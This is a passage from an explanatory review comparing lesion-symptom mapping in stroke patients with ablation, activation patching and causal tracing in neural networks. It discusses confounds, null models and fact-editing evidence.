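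These low figures exaggerate the failure, because any contribution above zero counted as a finding in simulations without noise. For graded redundant pairs in general, the wrong areas received 9% of the credit under prediction loss and 19% under the Shapley analysis, compared with 87% under the group comparison. The multivariate maps included many false areas but gave most of them very little weight.

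When the researchers added random exceptions to 10% of the scores for all-or-nothing redundant pairs, the Shapley analysis was still 98% accurate, but the share of credit given to the wrong areas rose from 12% to 23%. With 50% noise, that share reached 53%. For prediction loss, the share rose from 1% to 95% while accuracy was 100%. These two results are hard to reconcile, because a wrong area credited with more than a tiny contribution should have counted as an error.

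Other simulations found less benefit from multivariate methods. Sperber, Wiesen and Karnath found in 2019 that support vector regression shifted results along the brain's blood vessels much as voxel-by-voxel tests do, and that it needed at least 100 patients. In 2021, Ivanova and colleagues compared five univariate and eight multivariate methods on synthetic and real data and found that none was clearly best. The multivariate methods included sparse canonical correlation, for which Pustina and colleagues had reported a consistent advantage in 2018. Zavaglia and colleagues and Moore and colleagues both summarise the 2019 and 2021 studies.

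### Unstable maps of real deficits

A commentary on the near-perfect results offers one explanation for the disagreement. Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, argued that a method which favours short lists will excel whenever the researchers simulate a deficit with one or two causes. They demonstrated this on 180 stroke patients and 116 brain regions:

1. They simulated a deficit proportional to the damage in a single region, and added random noise.
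2. They drew 120 of the 180 patients at random and ran both a lasso regression and a separate correlation test for each region.
3. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted how often each region appeared in the results.
4. They did the same with the patients' real scores for selective attention and for visuoconstructive ability, which covers tasks such as copying a drawing.

On the simulated deficits, the correlation tests consistently flagged many regions that had no role, while the lasso identified the true region almost perfectly. On the real scores, the lasso's list of regions changed drastically from one draw of 120 patients to the next, even though any two draws from the same 180 people share 80 patients on average.

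Instability alone doesn't show what went wrong. Sperber and Umarova suggest that 120 patients may be too few, that the two abilities may depend on many regions, and that cognitive scores are noisy. They also suggest that the damage that matters may lie in white-matter connections, which a list of grey-matter regions leaves out. Finally, they suggest correlated damage as a cause, because when several regions are damaged together, small changes in the sample can determine which of them the lasso keeps.

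They regard this last problem as one of causal inference, which no prediction method solves by itself. In ordinary regression with a handful of variables, statisticians check for it with the variance inflation factor,

1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. In the 100-patient example the factor for B is 5.4, and textbooks often treat a value above 5 or 10 as a warning. Without the five patients who have damage to B alone, it is infinite. A statistician who saw such a value would distrust the coefficients, even though the regression already includes all the predictors. Sperber and Umarova object that lesion researchers have treated the same regression as the cure. They note that a few dozen patterns account for almost all the variation in damage across more than 900,000 voxels.

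Under this argument, multivariate methods could still help when some patients break the usual pattern of damage, as the five with damage to B alone do. In real strokes, few or no patients may have damage to one voxel but not to its neighbour on the same arterial branch.

Some lesion researchers have tried to make their results more stable with stability selection, a machine learning technique that repeats the analysis on many random halves of the sample and keeps only the regions it selects in most of them. This removes regions selected by chance, but not a region whose damage regularly accompanies the true cause, because that association is present in every half. In the example without the five informative patients, the lasso would select B in nearly every half, so stability selection would keep it.

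### The largest comparison

In their 2026 simulations, Moore and colleagues tested these methods on a far larger scale, running 384,780 analyses of lesions from 959 patients in Britain and Australia. They covered the brain with spheres of 4.2 cubic centimetres and kept the 671 that at least three lesions touched. In each simulation, one sphere was the true target, and a patient's deficit equalled the percentage of that sphere the lesion had destroyed. They varied which patients they included, the statistical test, and how they corrected for lesion volume and multiple tests.

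They judged each map by three measures. Coverage is the share of the target that the map marks as significant. The false positive rate, in their usage, is the share of significant voxels that lie outside the target. The Dice coefficient combines the two kinds of error:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of map + size of target)

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For instance, a map of 80 cubic centimetres that covers half of a 4.2-cubic-centimetre target has a coverage of 50%, a false positive rate of 97% and a Dice coefficient of 0.05.

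Those are close to the averages that univariate tests achieved. Of the univariate analyses, 72% found significant voxels, and a third of those maps missed the target entirely. On average, the maps with significant voxels covered 43.6% of the target, with a Dice coefficient of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 96.2%. Results were best where many lesions hit the target, as in the deep tissue that the middle cerebral artery supplies. The most accurate combination of settings, which included direct volume control and a strict permutation test, raised coverage to 68% and the Dice coefficient to 0.21, but the false positive rate was still 84%.

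Multivariate analysis takes much more computing time, so the team ran only 3,665 analyses with sparse canonical correlation and matched them to univariate analyses with the same patients, targets and settings:

| Measure | Univariate | Sparse canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with a significant result | 79.8% | 63.0% |
| Significant maps that touched the target | 52.7% | 44.2% |
| Coverage of the target | 24% | 15% |
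| False positive rate | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| Dice coefficient | 0.025 | 0.068 |

The multivariate maps were smaller. They contained less irrelevant tissue but also less of the target, which they missed more often. Moore and colleagues suggest that this size difference partly explains the earlier disagreement. Studies that favoured multivariate methods had mostly measured Dice coefficients or displacement, and both measures penalise large maps.

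A stricter significance threshold can also shrink a map. Univariate analyses that used the permutation test had an average false positive rate of 90.8% and an average Dice coefficient of 0.11, both better than the multivariate averages. The comparison is rough because the two sets of analyses differed in patients and settings, but it suggests that a more cautious univariate test can provide much of the gain credited to multivariate modelling.

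These figures are far worse than the 100% accuracy in Zavaglia and colleagues' simulations, although neither of the two main tests contained noise. The most likely reason is that choosing one area out of 41 is much easier than outlining a small sphere among one-millimetre voxels, which are nearly always damaged or spared together with their neighbours. The methods also differed, and Moore and colleagues caution that sparse canonical correlation may not represent support vector regression or other multivariate approaches. Their simulations had only one target at a time, so they could not test functions that depend on several critical areas, where multivariate methods have the clearest theoretical advantage.

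They recommend univariate tests for researchers who want to avoid missing an area and multivariate methods for those who want to avoid false findings. They also propose running both and trusting the areas that appear in both maps. Agreement between the maps is weaker evidence than it seems, because both analyses use the same lesions. In the version of the 100-patient example without the five informative patients, the univariate test ranks B first and the lasso also selects it.

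### Lesion network mapping and its critics

All of these methods look for a place that patients with the same symptom have in common. Often there isn't one. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for a common network instead, on the idea that damage to any part of a network can produce the same symptom. It has three steps:

1. Place each patient's lesion on a standard template of the brain.
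2. In brain scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, correlate activity at the site of the lesion with activity everywhere else. The result is a map of the places that are normally active together with the damaged site.
3. Combine the maps of all patients with the symptom, for example by keeping the places that connect to at least 75% of the lesions.

By 2026 more than 200 papers had used or discussed the approach, and at least seven clinical trials relied on it to choose where to stimulate patients' brains. In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the approach produces much the same map for almost any condition. Correlations between published maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disturbed sense of controlling one's own actions ranged from 0.62 to 0.89. The insula and the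 anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, kept appearing in maps for unrelated conditions.

The critics traced the similarity to the arithmetic. Let C be the table of connection strengths between all pairs of brain regions in healthy people, and let M have one row per patient that marks the damaged regions. The standard method then reduces to

network map = sum of the rows of M × C

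Each lesion picks out a row of C, and the method adds the rows up. Suppose that there are only three regions, with these illustrative strengths:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Region 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Region 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

If one patient has damage to region 2 and another to region 3, their rows sum to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.2. Region 1 comes first, although neither patient has damage there, because it is a hub with strong connections to everything. This result could be defended as the aim of the method, since region 1 is what the two lesions have in common. But once the lesions are scattered across all three regions, the map approaches the column totals of the table (2.4, 2.0 and 1.8) whatever the patients suffer from. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that with 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the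 map already correlated with such totals at more than 0.62.

Random lesions gave similar maps to real ones. The critics took the lesions from the study of disturbed control and moved them to random places 1,000 times, and the resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. They also compared 78 published maps with maps from synthetic lesions, and 70 of the published maps did not differ significantly from the synthetic ones, even by a lenient standard.

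The evidence that maps are nearly identical is more mixed than the most striking examples suggest. Across the 102 published maps the critics analysed, the average absolute correlation between maps was 0.40. At a correlation of 0.40, one map accounts for only 16% of the variation in another. The critics also report that nine basic properties of the healthy connection table explained 93% of the variation in the maps for which they had lesions. However, four of the nine describe the brain's normal modules, so they would also fit a map that correctly placed a visual deficit in the visual system. The high figure therefore does not by itself rule out real differences between conditions.

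The method's developers answered that they knew of the problem and already controlled for it. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, a January 2026 news report, Boes recommended comparing patients to well-matched groups that share the same nonspecific pattern, and testing whether the maps predict symptoms in new patients. Fox considered clinical benefit the most important test. Luca Cocchi, one of the critics, thought the method was probably beyond repair.

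*‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Fox and Shan Siddiqi then reanalysed their own data with statisticians and concluded that their maps were specific to each condition. They objected that the critics had left out specificity testing, which compares the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind others. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis. Van den Heuvel was not persuaded, because the additional tests still use a single table of healthy connections. He argues in his paper that a comparison with a large mixed set of lesions adds little, since the mixed set itself produces the hub pattern. That objection applies less to the closely matched groups that Boes recommends.

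*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a correction. The method moves each patient's lesion to random positions, preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions, to build 10,000 artificial network maps. A place counts as a finding only if the real lesions connect to it more consistently than the displaced ones do. Hubs therefore need more consistent connections to the real lesions than other regions do to count as findings.

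For 40 patients with visual deficits, the surviving regions were the visual cortex and the relay station that feeds it. For 43 patients with amnesia, they included the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. For 20 patients who stuttered, they were mainly in the putamen. No regions survived for 100 synthetic lesions, 100 real lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions, or 11 patients with migraine. The synthetic and mixed results are good evidence that the test controls the hub problem. The migraine result is harder to interpret, because the test could easily have missed a real network with so few patients.

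Cui and colleagues also compare related symptoms directly. Some patients are unaware of their own paralysis and others of their own blindness. When the researchers removed what the maps for these two groups had in common, what remained was mainly in the motor system for the first group and the visual system for the second. They tried the same procedure on brain scans of healthy people doing three kinds of memory task, where the expected answer is better known. The three maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.80 before the procedure and had almost no overlap after it. Subtracting a shared pattern should reduce overlap anyway, so the better test is whether the remainders match the tasks. They matched weakly, correlating at 0.13 to 0.33 with maps for the terms "spatial", "face" and "word" in a large database of imaging studies.

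This test also moves lesions to random positions, whereas real strokes fall along a few arteries. A set of stroke lesions could therefore differ from its displaced copies even if the difference had nothing to do with the symptom. The empty map for mixed lesions is somewhat reassuring, but mixing conditions also dilutes the pattern that any one disease produces. A stricter test would use comparison lesions from other stroke patients with the same distribution of damage.

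Even a map that passes such tests would show only that the lesions behind a symptom connect to certain places. Hirabayashi (2026) argues in the review *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that these correlations cannot establish which part of a circuit causes the symptom, or whether a treatment should activate or inhibit that part. Hirabayashi proposes testing the candidate circuits in animals, where researchers can switch chosen regions, cell types and connections on or off and observe the effect on behaviour.

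## Does the problem carry over when the experimenter chooses every ablation?

Stroke researchers study whatever damage the arteries happen to cause, and compare patients who have it with patients who don't. Researchers who study a neural network choose which components to ablate. They can run the same model on the same sentence with and without the ablation, then restore the component and ablate another.

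One-at-a-time ablation therefore avoids the error that distorted the lesion maps. If an experimenter could disable and restore the places in the 100-patient example one at a time in a healthy brain, disabling A1 or A2 would cause the deficit and disabling B would not. The result would no longer depend on finding five patients with damage to B alone.

This protection holds only when each run disturbs a single component. Researchers often have good reasons to disturb several at once, and the same component can then receive very different scores.

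### One small network under five designs

Consider an invented network with four components, P, Q, R and S. Its output is 2 if P or Q is intact, plus 1 if R is intact. S does nothing. The intact network scores 3, and P and Q form an OR gate, much like the backup heads in real language models that take over when another head fails. Five experimental designs give these effects:

| Design | P | Q | R | S |
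|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate each component alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate everything, then restore each component alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent random masks that ablate half the components | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent random masks that ablate a tenth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random masks that always ablate P, Q and S together | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With random masks, a component's effect is the average output when it is intact minus the average output when it is ablated. P makes a difference only in runs without Q, where it adds 2. If the masks ablate each component with probability q, then

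effect of P = 2q

This gives 1 for q = 0.5 and 0.2 for q = 0.1. As q approaches 0, nearly all the other components are intact and the result approaches that of one-at-a-time ablation. As q approaches 1, it approaches the result of restoring P alone. The first four designs therefore differ only in how much of the rest of the network is working. (The Shapley value, which averages over every order of restoring the components, is 1 for P, Q and R.)

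All four results are correct. Ablating P in a working network has no effect, and restoring P to a network that has lost everything else adds 2. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the same point about real experiments by defining each reported score as an average over a stated distribution of interventions. In one example, a random mask selects each internal variable with probability p, and the selected variables are overwritten with values from another input. "Changing p changes the claim being certified", Asiaee writes, because p = 0.1 tests mild disturbances and p = 0.5 tests much more severe ones.

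The last design gives 2 for S for a different reason. Suppose P, Q and S sit in the same layer, and the researcher always ablates the whole layer but then analyzes each component separately. Every run without S also lacks P and Q, so the output is 2 lower. Neither more runs of the same kind nor a regression could separate the three effects, because these runs determine only their sum.

Two more runs resolve the matter. Ablating S alone leaves the output at 3. Ablating P and Q but not S gives 1, the same as ablating all three. A network researcher can run both ablations, while a lesion researcher would have to wait for patients with the right damage.

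### How perturbations become linked again

Ablating a whole layer, or a window of adjacent layers, links the components inside it in the same way that P, Q and S are linked. The measured effect is correct for the whole layer or window, but a researcher would be wrong to attribute it to a single component inside.

The design of a network can also link properties that a researcher wants to separate. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read an image as a sequence and keep a running summary of it. When they replaced the outputs of all six attention blocks in the smallest model with average values, accuracy on 50,000 images fell by 20.6 percentage points. Doing the same to all six Mamba blocks lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. But within each stage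 of the model, every attention block comes after every Mamba block, so the difference could come from the type of block or from its depth. Testing more images would not separate these two explanations.

Tests of a proposed circuit combine even more perturbations, because they often ablate everything outside the circuit at once. In the small network, ablating Q and S leaves a circuit of P and R that still scores 3. A circuit of Q and R also scores 3. Ablating P within the first circuit lowers the score by 2, although ablating P alone in the whole network does not lower it.

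Choosing targets by a score can also hide components. A researcher who first ablates each component alone and then studies only those with an effect would keep R and drop P and Q. Later experiments on the selected components would miss P and Q too, however carefully the researcher ran them.

Replacement values create a less visible link. Replacing an output with its average changes some components' outputs more than others, and a disturbance may affect the rest of the network more at some points than at others. Kousar and Zia tested for this with a matched control. For each block, they calculated the change that mean ablation would make to the output vector, shuffled the entries of that change, and added the result to the block's normal output. This disturbance had the same size and location as the one from mean ablation, but it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed.

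In the smallest model, ablating single blocks reduced accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled changes reduced it by nearly as much. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference between the two was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Which block was disturbed mattered much more. Disturbances of about the same relative size reduced accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block.

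Equal damage doesn't prove that a block's computation is unimportant, because losing useful information and adding noise could do equal harm. The absolute difference is also small partly because these blocks do little damage on their own. As a fraction of the total damage, the part specific to a block's content was about as large in this model (0.20) as in Swin-T (0.24), but far smaller than in DeiT-Small (0.91). Both of those are attention-only classifiers. In DeiT-Small, the real and shuffled changes differed significantly in seven of 12 layers, which shows that the test can detect content when it matters.

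Content also mattered when Kousar and Zia disturbed whole groups. Ablating all six attention blocks together did 6.96 times as much damage as the single ablations added together. Shuffled changes to the same blocks, which kept the alignment between the blocks' disturbances, did only 2.52 times as much damage together as the sum of their effects when made one block at a time. Ablating the blocks one at a time therefore missed much of what they contribute together, as it does with P and Q.

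### Importing null models from neuroscience

The shuffled change is a null model, a comparison that keeps the structure of the experiment but removes the property of interest. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) urged interpretability researchers to borrow frameworks and methods from neuroscience. The workshop paper *A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that they should adopt the tools of network neuroscience, which describes the brain as a graph of connected regions, only together with the accompanying null models.

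It sets out what researchers must specify before any graph of a transformer means much: which components are the nodes, how measured effects become connections, which prompts they use, which null model they compare against, and what behaviour the graph should predict. One example is the "rich club", a set of highly connected nodes that also connect strongly to one another. Such nodes will share many connections by chance, so the test is a ratio:

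normalised rich-club score = observed connection among hubs / connection expected under the null model

The null model must give every node as many connections as it has in the real graph. Otherwise, the ratio only reflects the fact that hubs have many connections. Lesion network mapping had a similar problem when well-connected regions kept appearing in maps of unrelated conditions. In a transformer, the null model should also preserve the order of the layers.

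*A Path Already Walked* reports no transformer experiments, and it warns that the prompts, thresholds and null model chosen can each change the answer. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) has since applied this kind of statistics to attention heads and reports recovering known circuits. This is encouraging, but the check is not fully independent if those circuits were found by ablation and patching experiments that have their own biases.

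The comparison with brains is limited because researchers can observe every activation in a transformer and intervene on any of them. They therefore have less need to correct statistically for missing experiments. They still need null models, because choosing the ablation doesn't let them control how the rest of the network reacts.

### What the network does with a single patch

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that experiments that patch one place at a time cannot detect some interactions, because later components respond to the patch.

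Let a and b be the outputs of components A and B, each summarised by one number, and suppose that A feeds B through a simple linear connection:

b = ma + c

Patching A moves both numbers along this line. Patching B changes b while a stays at its normal value, a₀. Now take any explanation of how the output depends on a and b, and add the term

λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The second bracket is zero when the researcher patches A, and the first is zero when the researcher patches B, so the two explanations make the same predictions for any patch to just one component, whatever the value of λ. They disagree about what happens when both components change independently. A similar ambiguity arises when two voxels are always damaged together, but here it comes from the connection between A and B.

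The number of possibilities that single patches can't distinguish grows quickly with the number of components. Suppose the connections are linear and the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' outputs. With two components, the polynomial has ten coefficients, and single patches can determine seven combinations of them. With five components, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches can determine only 16 combinations, which leaves 71% of the possibilities undetermined. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two newer Qwen models, single patches did provide some evidence about every interaction of this form. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both places at once.

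Kadu and colleagues therefore propose running the missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, with 0 standing for a component's normal output. Their test is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If T is zero, changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. For P and Q in the small network, T is 1 − 3 − 3 + 3 = −2, so the effect of changing one while the other is intact differs from its effect when the other has changed.

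They applied the test to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John. There, S-Inhibition heads reduce attention to the repeated name, and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered a Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a typical run was 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. So in a real circuit, the effects of changing heads one at a time can be a good guide to the effects of changing them together.

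The researchers held the Name Mover's output at chosen values, so they didn't test how S-Inhibition heads alter what a Name Mover writes, which is the main role of those heads in the circuit. Holding component B fixed while changing component A measures only the part of A's effect that doesn't pass through B. That result can differ from A's total effect, which researchers measure by letting B respond, even when both measurements are correct.

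### What an intervention can establish

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts causal claims using a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest step is association, which concerns whether two things vary together. The middle step is intervention, which concerns whether changing one thing changes the other. The highest step is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one step does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

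They illustrate the ladder with refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the layer is the mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack. Similarly, patching head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Movers, can show that intervening on the head changes the model's choice of name on the tested prompts, but not that the head is *the* mechanism, because other heads may be able to produce the same result.

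Joshi and colleagues use the term estimand for the exact quantity that would answer a question. Even evidence from the right step of the ladder can fail to determine the estimand if several explanations fit equally well. The circuits P–R and Q–R both reproduce the full output of the small network, so calling either one "the circuit" implies that it is the only one, which the experiment did not test. Joshi and colleagues also note that a measured effect may reflect the source or strength of a patch instead of the variable the researcher meant to study.

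Joshi and colleagues place claims of necessity on the highest step, because such claims ask what the model would have done on a specific input without the component. This seems too strict for a fully specified ablation, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same input without the component and see the result, which nobody can do for a stroke patient. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching amounts to a counterfactual test. The researcher must still decide what replaces the component and whether later components may respond, and the meaning of "necessary" depends on both choices.

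In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The share fell to 47% when they stopped counting cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". A language model made the initial ratings under human supervision, and agreement among the seven models that repeated them was moderate. The study measured how readers could take the claims, and Joshi and colleagues caution against treating it as evidence that the papers' findings are wrong.

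### Telling bias from a different question

Two ablation results can disagree because one is biased or because they are meant to measure different things. To find out which, an experimenter can first define what each result is meant to measure by specifying the component, its replacement value, the other components ablated with it and how often, the inputs, and the measure of performance. The experimenter can then work out what each experiment would show with unlimited runs.

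- If each result would settle on its own stated quantity, and the quantities differ, both are correct answers to different questions.
- If a result would settle on something other than its stated quantity, it is biased.
- If several values of the stated quantity would fit the data equally well, the experiment cannot answer the question, and the researcher needs a new perturbation or an assumption that rules some values out.

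The scores of 0 and 2 for P are both correct. The score of 2 for S is biased as an estimate of the effect of ablating S alone, but correct as an estimate of the effect of ablating the layer that contains S. If a paper reports a component's "contribution" without defining which effect that is, readers can't tell whether the estimate is biased.

A researcher can also drift from one question to another during an experiment. Suppose the researcher wants to measure P's average effect under random masks that ablate half the components, but notices that the output often falls when Q is missing and starts to ablate Q in 90% of runs. The simple average now gives P an effect of 1.8 instead of 1. That would be correct for a network that usually lacks Q, but it is biased for the original question.

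Asiaee's correction multiplies each run's result by a weight, which is the probability of the run's mask under the original plan divided by that mask's probability under the new one. Runs without Q get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and runs with Q get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimate for P returns to 1. The correction works only if the new plan includes every mask in the original one. No weighting could recover the separate effect of S from runs that always ablate it along with P and Q.

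Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state the assumptions that connect an experiment to its causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section devoted to such assumptions. They warn that "Validation is not identification", as the rival circuits P–R and Q–R illustrate.

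By the same rule, Kousar and Zia's comparison of attention and Mamba blocks is correct for those two groups of blocks in that model, but it cannot show whether attention matters more than Mamba in general. To find that out, someone would have to train a comparable model with the blocks in a different order.

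## Does the choice of ablation target change which components look important?

Researchers can get different lists of important components from the same model, test sentences and replacement value by changing where they intervene. They choose the point in the computation, the size of the unit they ablate, and the layer and token position. They also choose which candidates to study further, often based on a first round of ablations.

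### Before or after the output projection

Each head in an attention layer separately produces a short vector, and the layer joins these vectors end to end. A matrix called the output projection then turns the joined vector into the update that the layer adds to the residual stream, so every entry of that update can contain a contribution from every head.

Suppose that a layer has two heads, that each outputs a single number, and that the stream has two entries. Head 1 outputs 2 and head 2 outputs 1. The projection multiplies head 1's output by (1, 2) and head 2's by (3, −1):

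update = 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, −1) = (5, 3)

Setting head 1's output to zero before the projection leaves (3, −1), which is head 2's contribution. Setting the first entry of the update to zero instead leaves (0, 3). This removes head 1's 2 units and head 2's 3 units from the first entry, but keeps the 4 units that head 1 wrote to the second.

Huang found existing code that zeroed entries after the projection, and measured the consequences in GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word, once with the correct method and once with the mistaken one. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller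 related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

The mistake is a structured confound, because the same slice of the update mixes the same heads in every run.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) notes that in some newer models, several heads can share the same keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head attends to and what it copies. These models need extra care because changing a shared vector disturbs every head that uses it.

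Even the correct ablation can give confusing results when heads cancel each other out. If one head adds 2 in some direction and another subtracts 2, the layer contributes nothing in that direction, but ablating either head shifts the stream by 2. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) gives this cancellation as a reason to measure a head's output before the projection.

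Other choices about where to intervene can matter less. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares ordinary ablation with a version that records all attention weights in an intact run and reuses them in the ablated run. In that version, the ablation changes the information that later heads carry but not their attention weights. The two versions gave similar results.

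In patching experiments, a head may show an effect only if the researcher also restores some nearby activations. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model compares numbers, reports that patching a single head into a corrupted residual stream has almost no effect. The researchers therefore also restored the stream from the previous layer at the same position. They used this restoration alone as a baseline so that they wouldn't attribute its effect to the head.

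### One layer or a window of layers

The best-known dispute about the size of the target concerns where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising patch, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject ("The Space Needle"). They then restored clean activations at one place at a time to see which places brought back the answer "Seattle".

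Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, regained 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

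The MLP result came from restoring several adjacent layers at once. To test how much this mattered, Zhang and Nanda (2023) also restored each layer separately and added up the effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of the same layers restored separately. They suggest that a window may stop corrupted information from passing through the layers it covers, or that the layers may do something together that none does alone.

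Using a window of layers also makes it harder to tell which layer matters. If only layer 15 mattered, every ten-layer window that included it would score equally well, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a sharper contrast in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model that fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing with a window of ten layers gave peaks at layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. With single layers, only the attention part of layer 0 stood out, recovering about 0.23 of the lost probability, while no MLP layer recovered more than about 0.03. Guo and colleagues call the later peak "an artefact of window stacking", a sum of many small contributions.

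Testing layers one at a time can also mislead. MLP layers 1 to 8 each recovered at most 0.03 when restored alone, which adds up to at most 0.24, but restoring them together recovered 0.781. Also restoring the attention part of layer 0 raised this to 0.943. Testing only single layers would have missed most of the mechanism. Small single-layer effects also cannot by themselves show that the later peak is an artefact, because the early MLP layers had equally small effects. Guo and colleagues rely on a further analysis, which indicates that the later layers pass the fact along rather than look it up a second time.

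*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read bar charts, treats results for a window of layers only as joint effects of those layers.

### Do traces show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. If a fact is stored where the trace locates it, editing there should work best.

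In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results predict editing success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

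ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, measures and models. Editing success did correlate with tracing results when they made the task resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to give the original answer anyway. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success better than the tracing results did.

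The traces could still be right despite this finding, because a trace tests whether the information already at a place can restore an answer, while an edit tests whether new information written there can override one. Many places may allow an override.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrated this for truthfulness. They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Pushing those heads' activations in a "truthful" direction improved the model's answers more than doing the same to random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of adjusting all the heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were as effective, and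 none of those five was good at distinguishing true from false answers.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that tracing results closely matched editing success across layers in LLaDA (a rank correlation of 0.98) but not in Dream, another diffusion model (0.33). In Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had indicated. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying every window of four layers on 500 facts they had set aside.

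They also checked the traces against two other methods, zeroing MLP outputs and estimating effects from gradients. All three located recall in the same early-to-middle layers, and both alternatives had rank correlations of at least 0.90 with tracing. This is good evidence that the location doesn't depend on the method. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of window size, because Park and Jo used windows of ten layers for all three methods.

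In the multimodal model Gemma 3, the choice of which layers to edit barely affected how often edits succeeded. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 94.77% for the last three layers, 95.22% for layers chosen by causal tracing, and 96.00% for layers chosen separately for each input. Causal tracing helped more on a fine-grained measure of how well edits generalised, with a score of 75.01 compared with 70.90 for the last three layers.

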